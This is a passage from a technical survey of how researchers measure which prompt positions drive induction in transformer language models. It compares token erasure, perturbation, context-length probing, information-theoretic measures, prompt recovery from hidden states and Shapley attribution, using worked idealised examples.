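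The gap in the idealised example is similar in proportion under Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Liu and colleagues used to measure influence. This symmetric variant of KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Replacing the match token gives 0.76 bits, and replacing the source token gives 0.90 bits.

One remedy is to average the model's predictions over plausible substitutes for the erased word, as *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) does. In a random string, every token is an equally plausible substitute, including B itself. If the experimenter tries all 50,000 tokens in the source position, B gets a probability of 0.9 when the substitute is B and about 0.000002 otherwise. These probabilities average exactly 1/50,000, so the increase in surprisal falls to 15.5 bits and the gap disappears. But 90% of that average comes from the single case in which the substitute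 is B. A random sample of 100 substitutes would almost always miss that case and give an increase of 18.8 bits. Averaging the surprisals instead of the probabilities would also leave the gap in place.

It's simpler to record the probabilities of both B and its replacement, C. If C's probability rises to 0.9 when it takes the source position, the model still found that position and copied the token there. If B's probability returns to chance after the match token is replaced, the model could no longer find the source position.

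Published comparisons of erasure methods found smaller differences, but they didn't test induction. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared hiding tokens with replacing them at random when checking explanations of next-word predictions. The two methods gave nearly the same results in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, random replacement made the explanations look slightly less faithful. In both models, the choice of erasure method didn't change the ranking of explanation methods. The test erased tokens an explanation had already marked as unimportant, so there was little for the model to copy.

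*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deleting tokens, hiding them and replacing them with mask tokens. Averaging is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, but for a source token it would mix effects that mean different things.

### Mask tokens, padding and unfamiliar inputs

Whether a mask token works as a blank depends on how the model was trained. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without giving the model an input unlike its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one as its baseline because its model was trained to fill in masked tokens, and so learned to treat the mask as missing information. It also points out that left-to-right models have no such token. To them, padding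 tokens and zero vectors are unfamiliar inputs rather than blanks. Most research on induction uses left-to-right models, so the second paper's argument is the relevant one here.

Unfamiliar inputs can give misleading scores. In the input-marginalization study, replacing words with zeros gave high importance to punctuation and words like "to" in text classifiers. In the same study, replacing words with a token for unknown words identified important words less accurately than averaging over substitutes.

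Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this happens using a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves the mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. Its answer then depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights, yet every importance score is measured against that answer. They don't dispute that the erasure caused the change in the prediction, but they object that people read the score as a description of what the model learned from data when it partly reflects those accidents.

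They addressed this by also training the classifiers on inputs with most of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the classifiers much more robust to erasure. Applying this method to induction would mean studying a retrained model instead of the original.

When a prompt is a string of random tokens, replacing one token with another random token gives a prompt that the experimenter was just as likely to have drawn. Any difference in the model's output therefore can't come from one prompt being more unusual than the other. This doesn't hold for natural text, where a random token in the middle of a sentence is itself surprising.

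*DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. This preserves the prompt's length and token positions, but in many models' training data the end-of-sequence token separates unrelated documents, so these models may have learned to ignore what comes before it. Placing it anywhere between the pair and the query could then weaken induction and make that position look important, even if the original token there played no part in induction.

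Padding can disrupt a model that is able to attend to it. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, inserted padding tokens without masking them in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Even small amounts shifted the models' internal states, and the smaller models wrote worse text. Masking the padding avoids this problem, but then the mask erases the information and the choice of token makes no difference.

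For induction on random strings, random replacement is the best default. It works on all three tokens that matter, and its one known distortion, at the source token, is easy to calculate. Hiding is a useful second test because, unlike random replacement, it doesn't supply a wrong answer to copy. However, it misses the query token, which would change any count of how many positions matter.

### Small perturbations and the shift from match to source

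The closest published experiment to an erasure profile for induction doesn't remove any tokens. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, shrank one token's vector slightly at the model's input and measured how the residual stream changed at every later position and layer. The shrinkage has the form

$$x_i \rightarrow (1 - \varepsilon)\, x_i$$

where $\varepsilon = 0$ leaves the vector alone and $\varepsilon = 1$ sets it to zero. The prompts repeated a string of 64 random tokens, and the results are averages over 32 such prompts. The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL.

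Luick measured the response in three ways: the length of the change in the stream, the angle between the old and new streams, and the angle between the change and the old stream. These measures describe internal states, not the probability of the source token, so a large response doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in Gemma, the final layer's response had a clear peak 63 positions after the perturbed token. A response at this offset means that a query token is responding to its source token. For example, the token at position 10 appears again at position 74, so the model has to predict it at position 73, which is 63 positions after the source. A response at offset 64 means that a query token is responding to its match token.

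The peak in the final layer therefore matches what induction should produce. It rose sharply at position 63 and faded over the following positions, much like the response just after the perturbed token.

The shape of the response stayed the same for $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.3. Below 0.1, the length of the change was proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the angular measure, one minus the cosine, was proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The length scaled the same way in all three models over a hundredfold range of $\varepsilon$.

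This stability shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular choice of $\varepsilon$, but it isn't evidence for induction. Any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change, and one minus the cosine of a small angle grows with the square of that angle. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found the same proportionality when perturbing a single token's state without any repeated string. The response grew as the perturbation size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Below a certain perturbation size, rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic keep the response from shrinking further, so smaller perturbations don't always give cleaner measurements.

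The peak also moved from layer to layer. In Gemma's early layers, the response was strongest at offset 64. The peak shifted to 63 mostly between about the 15th and 20th of 26 layers. In GPT-2-XL, the peak made the same shift smoothly between about the 15th and 30th of 48 layers. In Llama, it moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling at 63.

The query position seems to respond first to the earlier copy of its own token and later to the token it is about to predict. An early response at offset 64 would also fit the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, in which a head at the query token attends to the match token and copies its location. Luick's measure can't distinguish that mechanism from heads that simply attend to earlier copies of the same token.

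The early-layer results also need caution because Luick scaled each layer's response to its own maximum. The plots show where the response peaks in each layer, but not how strong it is compared with other layers. All three models normalise the stream before it reaches the first attention heads, so shrinking a vector by 5% should barely change those heads' input. The peak at offset 64 in Gemma's first layer is therefore probably very small.

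In the minimal circuit, fully erasing either the source token or the match token destroys the prediction, so the final peak at 63 doesn't mean that the source token matters more. A small perturbation of the match token has little effect when the head's attention is already near its maximum, which is also why gradient methods underestimate that token's importance. The source token affects what the head copies, so the effect of perturbing it doesn't saturate in the same way. Luick's results stop well short of $\varepsilon = 1$, where the two tokens' effects might be more similar.

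In Gemma, attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed about equally to the total response at offset 63. Attention produced noticeable jumps in layers 6 and 22, and feed-forward blocks produced most of a sharp rise in the last two layers. The change in the stream was nearly perpendicular to the original stream, with cosines below 0.1 after the first layer. Luick suggests that induction occupies a separate, perpendicular part of the stream. The low cosines are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

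The averaging limits what the experiment can say about individual positions. For each offset $\Delta j$, Luick averaged over every pair of positions that far apart:

$$\overline{C}(\Delta j) = \frac{1}{T - \Delta j} \sum_i C_{i,\, i + \Delta j}$$

Here $C_{i,j}$ is the response at position $j$ to a perturbation at position $i$, and $T$ is the length of the prompt. A response of 2 in the first half of the string and 0 in the second half would give the same average as a response of 1 throughout. Such differences are likely because some heads use the longer matches that become available later in the second copy. Luick shows full grids for a few cases, but the scaling and layer results use the averages.

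Luick tested only random tokens and says the method remains unproven on real text. Combinations of tokens probably matter more in real text, but the experiment perturbed one token at a time.

A related method, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), comes closer to an erasure profile. It calculates how far a tiny change to each input token could move the output in a chosen direction, such as the one that raises B's logit. One backward pass through the model scores every position, whereas an erasure profile for a 100-token prompt takes 101 runs. But the method also misses the match token, because it too measures only the response to small changes.

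### When the same name helps and hurts

Erasing a token can also improve a prediction, even when erasing another copy of it makes the prediction worse. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this in a name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer Mary. The task isn't pure induction, because the model should give the name that appears once instead of copying the repeated one.

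The experiment used Pythia models at different stages of training. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model tended to give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and it got only 32% of prompts right. By the end of training, it gave the right name a much higher logit. At both stages, a random vector of the same length replaced the model's internal state at one position in layers 3 to 5. The table gives the change in the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name, so a positive number means the replacement helped.

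| Position replaced | After 2,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Token just after that mention | −0.82 | −4.45 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| The name mentioned once | −3.54 | −9.06 |

At the end of training, disrupting the first "John" helped the model, while disrupting the second hurt it. The second mention was the only position whose effect changed sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin trace this change to an attention head that attends to the second mention and lowers the repeated name's logit. The share of that head's attention on the second mention rose from less than 1% after 2,000 steps to 93% by the end of training.

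These are effects of replacing internal states, which can hold information from other tokens, so they don't belong on an erasure profile. For example, Dahiya and Blondin included the token just after the first mention as a structural control, yet disrupting it hurt performance by 4.45 at the end of training, more than disrupting the second mention did. A previous-token head would write the repeated name into that position, so the effect may have little to do with the token there.

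They also replaced the token itself, changing the second mention to a third name and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. After 2,000 steps, this improved the logit difference by 0.83 and raised accuracy from 31% to 50%. A different third name gave a very similar improvement, while changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the same edit improved the logit difference by 0.46 early in training but worsened it by 4.08 at the end.

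The edit both removed the repetition and introduced a new name, so it can't show which change mattered. Replacing a match token has the same problem. Trying several replacements, as Dahiya and Blondin did, at least checks whether the effect depends on the token chosen.

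## Measuring how much information the context supplies

The reverse of erasing tokens from a full prompt is to start with little context, add more, and record how far the surprisal of the next token falls. In the idealised model used for the erasure methods, adding the earlier "A B" lowers the surprisal of B from 15.61 bits to 0.15. The reduction can be negative for a single prediction, as when earlier mentions of "Mrs Dursley" make "Mrs Potter" harder to predict. The average reduction over many texts equals the mutual information between the context and the next token only if the model's probabilities are correct both with and without the context.

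### Loss late and early in a text

Olsson and colleagues measured the drop on ordinary text. Their in-context learning score is the loss (average surprisal) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Under that definition a model that benefits from context has a negative score, but they report the drop as a positive number:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In models with more than one layer, $S$ rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. Before this period, the loss largely stopped improving after the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept improving well beyond that token. In small models without feed-forward blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of $S$.

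This is good evidence that context helps and that, in small models, induction heads provide most of the benefit. It doesn't show which parts of the context matter. The score compares predictions of two different tokens, each with its whole context intact, and the prediction at token 500 could depend on three earlier tokens or on three hundred. It is also unclear how many predictions account for the drop. If induction saved 15.5 bits each time it applied, it would explain the drop by applying to an additional 1 in 27 tokens at position 500 compared with position 50. If it saved 3 bits, it would have to apply to about an additional 1 in 5.

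The early loss also affects the score. Olsson and colleagues warn that predictions at token 50 keep improving during training, so a constant score of 0.4 nats can hide changes in how the model uses context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes that one model can score higher than another by predicting early tokens worse, without predicting late ones better. The paper therefore also plots each model's loss by position in the text, relative to a baseline model.

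*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects the score. A model with 1 billion parameters was trained without the loss on tokens that induction could have predicted, meaning any token that completed a pair seen earlier in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random strings correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random.

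During ordinary training the late-minus-early score jumped, while in the model that ignored repeated pairs it got worse. Yet by the end of training the two models did about equally well on 34 tasks that require answers that aren't copied from the examples, such as naming a country's capital, with average accuracies of 20.6% and 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that induction couldn't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared. The main comparison used one training run per condition, but the result suggests that the score on ordinary text mostly reflects copying. This makes it a better measure of induction than of in-context learning in general, which it measures poorly, but it doesn't show which prompt positions carry the information.

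### Growing the window backwards

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, assign credit to each position by keeping the predicted token fixed and changing how much of the preceding text the model receives. They start with only the last token of the prompt, then add earlier tokens one at a time, up to a total of 1,023. Each token's credit is the change in the prediction when that token is added.

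Let $P_{n,c}$ be the model's prediction for token $n+1$ from the $c$ tokens before it. Cífka and Liutkus measure how far this is from the prediction with the longest window:

$$D_{n,c} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{n,c_{\max}} \parallel P_{n,c})$$

The token at position $m$ enters when the window reaches $n-m+1$ tokens, so its credit is

$$\Delta D_{n,m} = D_{n,\,n-m} - D_{n,\,n-m+1}$$

(The paper prints both window lengths one lower, which fits a slightly different way of counting.) Although the paper doesn't point it out, these credits add up to the total change. In the sum, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

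$$\sum_{m=n-c_{\max}+1}^{n-1} \Delta D_{n,m} = D_{n,1} - D_{n,c_{\max}} = D_{n,1}$$

The last step holds because the KL divergence between the longest window's prediction and itself is zero. If surprisal is used instead of KL divergence, the credits add up to the total drop in surprisal. The query token, at position $n$, is in the window from the start, so it gets no credit unless the experimenter also records a prediction made without it.

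The method needs only the model's output probabilities. One run over a stretch of text gives a prediction from the first token, a prediction from the first two tokens, and so on. Starting a run at each token of an $N$-token document therefore covers every window length for every prediction in about $N$ runs. Starting in the middle of a sentence is reasonable for GPT-style models because their training data consists of long texts cut at arbitrary points.

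Cífka and Liutkus applied this to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on eight English documents with 20,672 tokens in total. Most of the improvement came from windows of 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, the loss levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens, but for proper nouns it kept falling. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short windows, but became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens. Proper nouns in the context also received the most credit on average, which would fit copying. Cífka and Liutkus offer another explanation, that larger models recognise names from their training data and use them to identify the topic.

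On average, the size of the credits fell smoothly with distance, roughly as a power law. Individual predictions usually changed gradually, but with a few large jumps when an important word entered the window, such as "owl" for the prediction "birds". The smooth average therefore doesn't show that each prediction draws evenly on its context. These models are small and old by current standards, so the window lengths may not apply to newer ones.

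In the idealised model of induction, the method gives all the credit to the match token, although replacing either the match token or the source token destroys the prediction. In a planted-pair prompt, the growing window reaches the source token, B, before the match token, A. When B enters, there is no earlier A for the query token to match, so the surprisal stays at 15.61 bits. When A enters, the surprisal drops to 0.15 bits, and the match token is credited with the full 15.5-bit reduction. Adding the tokens in a different order would change the split. Cífka and Liutkus warn more generally that a high credit means that a token matters given the text that follows it, not that it matters by itself.

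### Usable information

How much information a context supplies also depends on the predictor using it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a text that contains a user's hashed password, a scrambled code computed from the password. The code has high mutual information with the password, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could test every possible password and find the few that fit. No practical predictor can do this, so the code doesn't help it predict the password.

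Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only what a chosen class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. For a context $X$ and a next token $Y$, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{p_1 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_1(Y)\big] - \inf_{p_2 \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_2(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Each "inf" is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can reach. In practice, a researcher trains one model without the extra context and another with it, then subtracts the second loss from the first.

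Induction shows why the class of models matters. The mutual information between "A B ... A" and the next token depends only on the text, but an ordinary one-layer transformer can use little of that information because it can't build the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models gained little from longer contexts until the researchers changed the architecture so that each attention key blended the current token with the previous one, which let the models extract more from the same text.

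O'Connor and Andreas used the definition to find out which features of a distant context matter. They altered a block of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and trained a separate model with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia articles for each kind of alteration. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

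where each $L$ is the loss on new text of a model trained with the block altered, intact or missing. A value of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing useful, and a value of 1 means that the block might as well have been missing. The table gives the results separately for the first 256 tokens after the block and for the next 256.

| Alteration to the block | Information removed, first 256 tokens | Information removed, next 256 tokens |
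|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace the block with the text just before it | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | None (predictions improved) |

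According to the paper's abstract, shuffling words within sentences or keeping only nouns removes less than 15% of the information. The detailed results include larger losses, of 20% for keeping only nouns and 55% for shuffling words within sentences among the more distant tokens.

Deleting words can't add usable information, so the improvement in the last row must come from how O'Connor and Andreas estimated that information. They suspect that the models with the full block overfitted their training data. The percentages also describe small amounts. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity (2 raised to the average surprisal in bits) by roughly 4%, which is a drop in surprisal of only about 0.06 bits per token.

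Some of the pattern fits induction, but other uses of local word order would produce it too. Shuffling all the words breaks nearly every adjacent pair. Shuffling intact groups of three words keeps two of every three pairs, and this removed much less information. O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words, not tokens, so even their harshest shuffle kept the pieces of a name like "Dursley" together, and a model could still complete the name by induction.

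### What retraining changes

Training a new model for each alteration takes a lot of compute, but it separates the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. For comparison, O'Connor and Andreas also trained one model on ordinary text and altered its context only during testing. Shuffling words within groups of three still did little harm, but deleting words did a great deal, even though models trained on text with the same deletions had lost little usable information. Most of that damage came from giving the model a kind of text it hadn't trained on. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to erasure.

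Retraining also changes what the experiment measures, because the new model can learn another way to find the answer. In an idealised case, a planted-pair prompt has 100 earlier tokens and the experimenter always replaces the match token. A fixed model that relies on induction falls to chance and loses 15.5 bits. A model trained on these altered prompts could learn that the answer is always one of the 100 earlier tokens and guess among them, which gives a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If the pair always sat in the same place, the model could learn to copy from that place and lose nothing.

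Usable information describes what some model in a given class could get from a context, while an erasure profile describes what one trained model actually gets from it.

### Why mutual information can't locate a position

Another idea is to measure the mutual information between the source token and the internal state at each position, and to look for where it is high. This fails in a deterministic network. A transformer computes its states from the prompt without any randomness. If two different prompts never produce the same state, the state determines the prompt, and no uncertainty about the prompt remains once the state is known. With $X$ for the prompt and $h$ for the state,

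$$I(X; h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h) = H(X)$$

A prompt of 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains 1,561 bits of information. The state contains all of it, including the information about filler tokens that play no part in the prediction.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that standard left-to-right transformers almost certainly meet this condition. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. For two different prompts, their proof treats the distance between the final states at the last tokens as a function of the model's parameters. The parts of a standard transformer are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The first case is ruled out because some parameters separate the two prompts,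 such as those that make a head attend to the first token where they differ. A randomly initialised model therefore gives the two prompts different states with probability one. They then prove that any finite number of gradient descent steps preserves this.

They also looked for exceptions in six trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same state in any model. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

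A model's state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the theorem applies at each position. The final state at the source token's position, and at every later position, determines what the source token was, so mutual information with the source token is the same at all of these positions. The theorem also covers untrained networks, so the states of a random network that can't perform induction have exactly as much mutual information with the source token as those of a trained network that can.

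The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. A state in GPT-2 small consists of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most $2^{12{,}288}$ distinct states. There are about $2^{15{,}990}$ possible prompts of the full 1,024 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state. Mutual information is still not useful for locating tokens in short prompts, because a state has far more capacity than those prompts require.

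### Recovering the prompt in practice

Information that is present may still be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the states at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then repeats this at each later position, using the tokens already recovered. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took about an hour.

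Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, had much less success with a different method. Badger started from random input vectors, adjusted them by gradient descent until they produced nearly the same last-layer states as the real prompt, and converted them back into tokens. The method recovered little or nothing of the prompt from small transformers built to model simple children's stories, but it worked far better on "masked mixers", which replace attention with a fixed set of weights between positions. Badger takes this as evidence that attention loses most of the input information, although the difference between the two architectures shrank substantially with ten times as much training.

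A failed recovery can mean that the information is missing or that the search didn't find it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, give a clear example of the second. They also used gradient descent, but on one position at a time, and then ran the model on the closest tokens to see which reproduced the state. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many gradient steps. Most of the prompts that the smaller search missed were therefore recoverable. Badger's method adjusted all positions together and never checked candidates, so its failures are weak evidence that the transformers had lost information.

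Badger's result still measures how much one kind of search can extract, which is closer to usable information than to mutual information. The distinction also matters inside the model, because an induction head can't try thousands of tokens to work out which one came before the source. It can use the match token's identity only if its own key matrix can extract it. A linear probe imitates this more closely than either of these searches does.

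Recovering a prompt from all its states also reveals little about how information moves between positions, because each state is mostly used to identify the token at its own position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. Badger tried this with gradient descent but, for contexts of around 512 tokens, could not accurately recover the earlier tokens from either transformers or masked mixers.

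### Entropy at each position

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid internal states and work only with the model's output probabilities. They calculate how uncertain each prompt token would be if it were the only one missing. A left-to-right model gives the probability of a token from the tokens before it, but Bayes' rule makes it possible to include the tokens after it as well. For a candidate token $v$ at position $\mu$,

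$$q_\mu(v) = \frac{P(v,\ \text{later tokens} \mid \text{earlier tokens})}{\sum_u P(u,\ \text{later tokens} \mid \text{earlier tokens})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy of $q_\mu$, which they call contextual entropy, is low when the rest of the prompt nearly determines the token. Shilpika and colleagues compute it once from the prompt alone and once from the prompt and the model's response together, and take the KL divergence between the two distributions. They also define an attribution score. It is the logarithm of the response's probability given the full prompt, divided by its average probability over all candidates for the missing token, weighted by $q_\mu$.

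The table gives these quantities in bits for the planted-pair prompt and the idealised model, with B as the response. The calculations leave out the few candidates that already appear elsewhere in the prompt.

| Missing token | Entropy without the response | Entropy with the response | KL divergence | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 15.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Match | 15.6 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
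| Query | 15.6 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Filler | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |

The response B is strong evidence that the missing source token was B, so the entropy there almost disappears, falling by 13.6 bits. It is much weaker evidence about the match token, because there is a 47% chance that the missing token was A and a 53% chance that it was something else and B came up by chance. The entropy for the match token therefore falls by only 6.4 bits, although the prediction needs both tokens. The attribution score is a better counterpart to an erasure profile because it measures how much the response depended on the missing token, whereas the drop in entropy measures how well the response identifies that token. The attribution score is 1 bit lower for the match token than for the source token because one of the 50,000 candidates for the match token is A itself, which restores the match.

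Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Tokens with attribution scores near zero usually had low contextual entropy, meaning they were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. But for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many tokens were both hard to guess and irrelevant to the response, which Shilpika and colleagues interpret as a sign of incomplete training.

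The measures also sometimes disagreed on real prompts. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" had an attribution score near zero but a KL divergence of 12.15. The model's response began with "1997", and given that response, "in" became more probable than the question mark.

All these quantities assume that the model is a good estimate of how probable texts are. Shilpika and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and apply Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities. The assumption can be tested on random strings because the experimenter knows their true probabilities, which nobody knows for natural text. Filler should have the full 15.6 bits of entropy, and a lower figure would show that the model favours some tokens without reason. High entropy at an irrelevant token isn't a sign of incomplete training here, since random filler is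 unpredictable by design.

The exact calculation is hard to do in practice because it needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that is about 5 million runs, compared with 101 for an erasure profile.

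## When positions duplicate each other or work only together

An erasure profile scores each position by erasing it and leaving the others intact. This leave-one-out score is easy to interpret if each token adds a fixed amount to the prediction, whatever else is in the prompt. Induction violates that assumption because the match and source tokens contribute to the prediction only when both are present, and because a second copy of "A B" can hide the effect of erasing the first.

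### One pair

The planted-pair prompt and idealised model from the erasure calculations show how much the scores can differ. With the query token always in place, the intact pair lowers the surprisal of B by 15.5 bits, and hiding either token of the pair returns the model to chance.

Leave-one-out assigns 15.5 bits to the match token and 15.5 bits to the source token. Each score is correct, since losing either token removes the whole 15.5-bit gain, but the scores can't be read as shares of that gain because they add up to 31 bits, twice its size.

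Context length probing assigns all 15.5 bits to the match token because its window grows backwards and reaches the source token first. If the window grew forwards from the start of the prompt, the source token would get all the bits instead.

Shapley values avoid this dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the tokens could enter. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, apply them to language models by treating tokens as the players and some quality of the prediction as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff when only the tokens in $S$ are present, which here is the drop in B's surprisal. The value of token $i$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens is

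$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[\, v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \,\big]$$

where $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in order $R$.

The match token adds 15.5 bits in the half of the orders where it enters after the source token, and nothing in the other half. Its Shapley value is therefore about 7.7 bits, as is the source token's. If the query token also counted as a player, each of the three would have a Shapley value of about 5.2 bits.

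Only Shapley values divide the full payoff among the tokens and meet these three conditions. A token that never changes the payoff gets zero, two tokens that always change it by the same amount get equal values, and when two payoffs are added, each token's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The Shapley value averages a token's contribution over every order in which the tokens can be added. The leave-one-out score is the token's contribution when it is added last, which happens in one of every $n$ orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the two scores can't be equal except in a degenerate case, but they overlook an important exception in their proof. If each token's contribution doesn't depend on which others are present, it is the same in every order, so the two scores are equal.

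### Two identical pairs

Now suppose that "A B" occurs twice before the final A. Either pair is enough for the full 15.5 bits, and having both adds nothing. (The experimenter hides tokens here, because replacing one B would give the model two different continuations of A to choose from.)

Leave-one-out gives zero to all four tokens. Growing the window backwards gives all the credit to the later match token, because the model already predicts B by the time the earlier pair enters. In the Shapley calculation, the token that completes the first intact pair in each order gets all 15.5 bits. Each of the four tokens does this in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of about 3.9 bits.

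| Method | Question it answers | One pair: match, source | Two pairs: earlier match, earlier source, later match, later source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much does the prediction lose without this token alone? | 15.5, 15.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Growing the window backwards | How much does each token add to the text after it? | 15.5, 0 | 0, 0, 15.5, 0 |
| Shapley values | How can the tokens share the total gain, whatever their order? | 7.7, 7.7 | 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 |

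The leave-one-out scores of zero are correct, since the prediction survives the loss of any one token, but they don't mean that the model isn't using the pairs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the same problem for any two representations that play an identical role when only one is necessary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports it for groups of language-model agents working on a task. In one case with redundant agents, a reference estimate credited three roles with 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

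Shapley values can't always distinguish tokens that duplicate each other from tokens that work only together. If a prediction needed four tokens jointly, as it might with a head that matches longer prefixes, each token would get 3.9 bits, the same as each token in two interchangeable pairs. Leave-one-out would separate these cases by giving each token 15.5 bits in the first and zero in the second. An experimenter who wants to know how many positions a prediction needs should therefore report both measures.

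### Erasing several tokens at once

The most direct fix is to erase tokens in groups. The run counts below are for a prompt with 128 tokens to score. Leave-one-out takes 129 runs on such a prompt, including one with the prompt intact.

Erasing each adjacent pair in turn takes 128 runs. When the prompt contains one "A B", erasing both tokens loses 15.5 bits, the same as erasing either alone, so their leave-one-out scores measure the same loss. When it contains two copies, erasing one adjacent pair still loses nothing.

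Erasing all earlier copies of a token together solves this and takes at most 129 runs. Erasing both earlier A's loses 15.5 bits, and so does erasing both B's. The experimenter has to know which tokens duplicate each other, which is simple for random strings but harder for natural text, where different words can supply the same information.

Without that knowledge, the experimenter can erase every set of two tokens. There are 8,128 such sets, for a total of 8,257 runs including the single erasures and the intact prompt. In the two-pair example, the prediction fails for the four sets that take one token from each pair. With a third copy of the pair, the experimenter would need to erase sets of three, and there are 341,376 of those.

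Larger blocks need fewer runs but locate the information less precisely. Sixteen blocks of eight tokens take 17 runs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a block can also be a single player in the Shapley calculation. Computing exact values for 16 blocks takes 65,536 runs. If each pair sits inside its own block, each of those two blocks gets 7.7 bits.

A search method called TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps only the highest-scoring pieces. It scores a piece both by removing it and by testing it without the rest of the context. The second test would give each intact "A B" the full 15.5 bits, even with a duplicate elsewhere. But once the search split a duplicated pair into separate tokens, both tests would give each token zero, so the search can find the pairs but can't score their tokens.

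### Random subsets and a fitted model

Exact Shapley values for 128 tokens would take $2^{128}$ runs, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so researchers estimate them from randomly chosen orders. One hundred orders take about 12,700 runs. In the one-pair example, each order gives the match token either 0 or 15.5 bits, and averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of about 0.8 bits.

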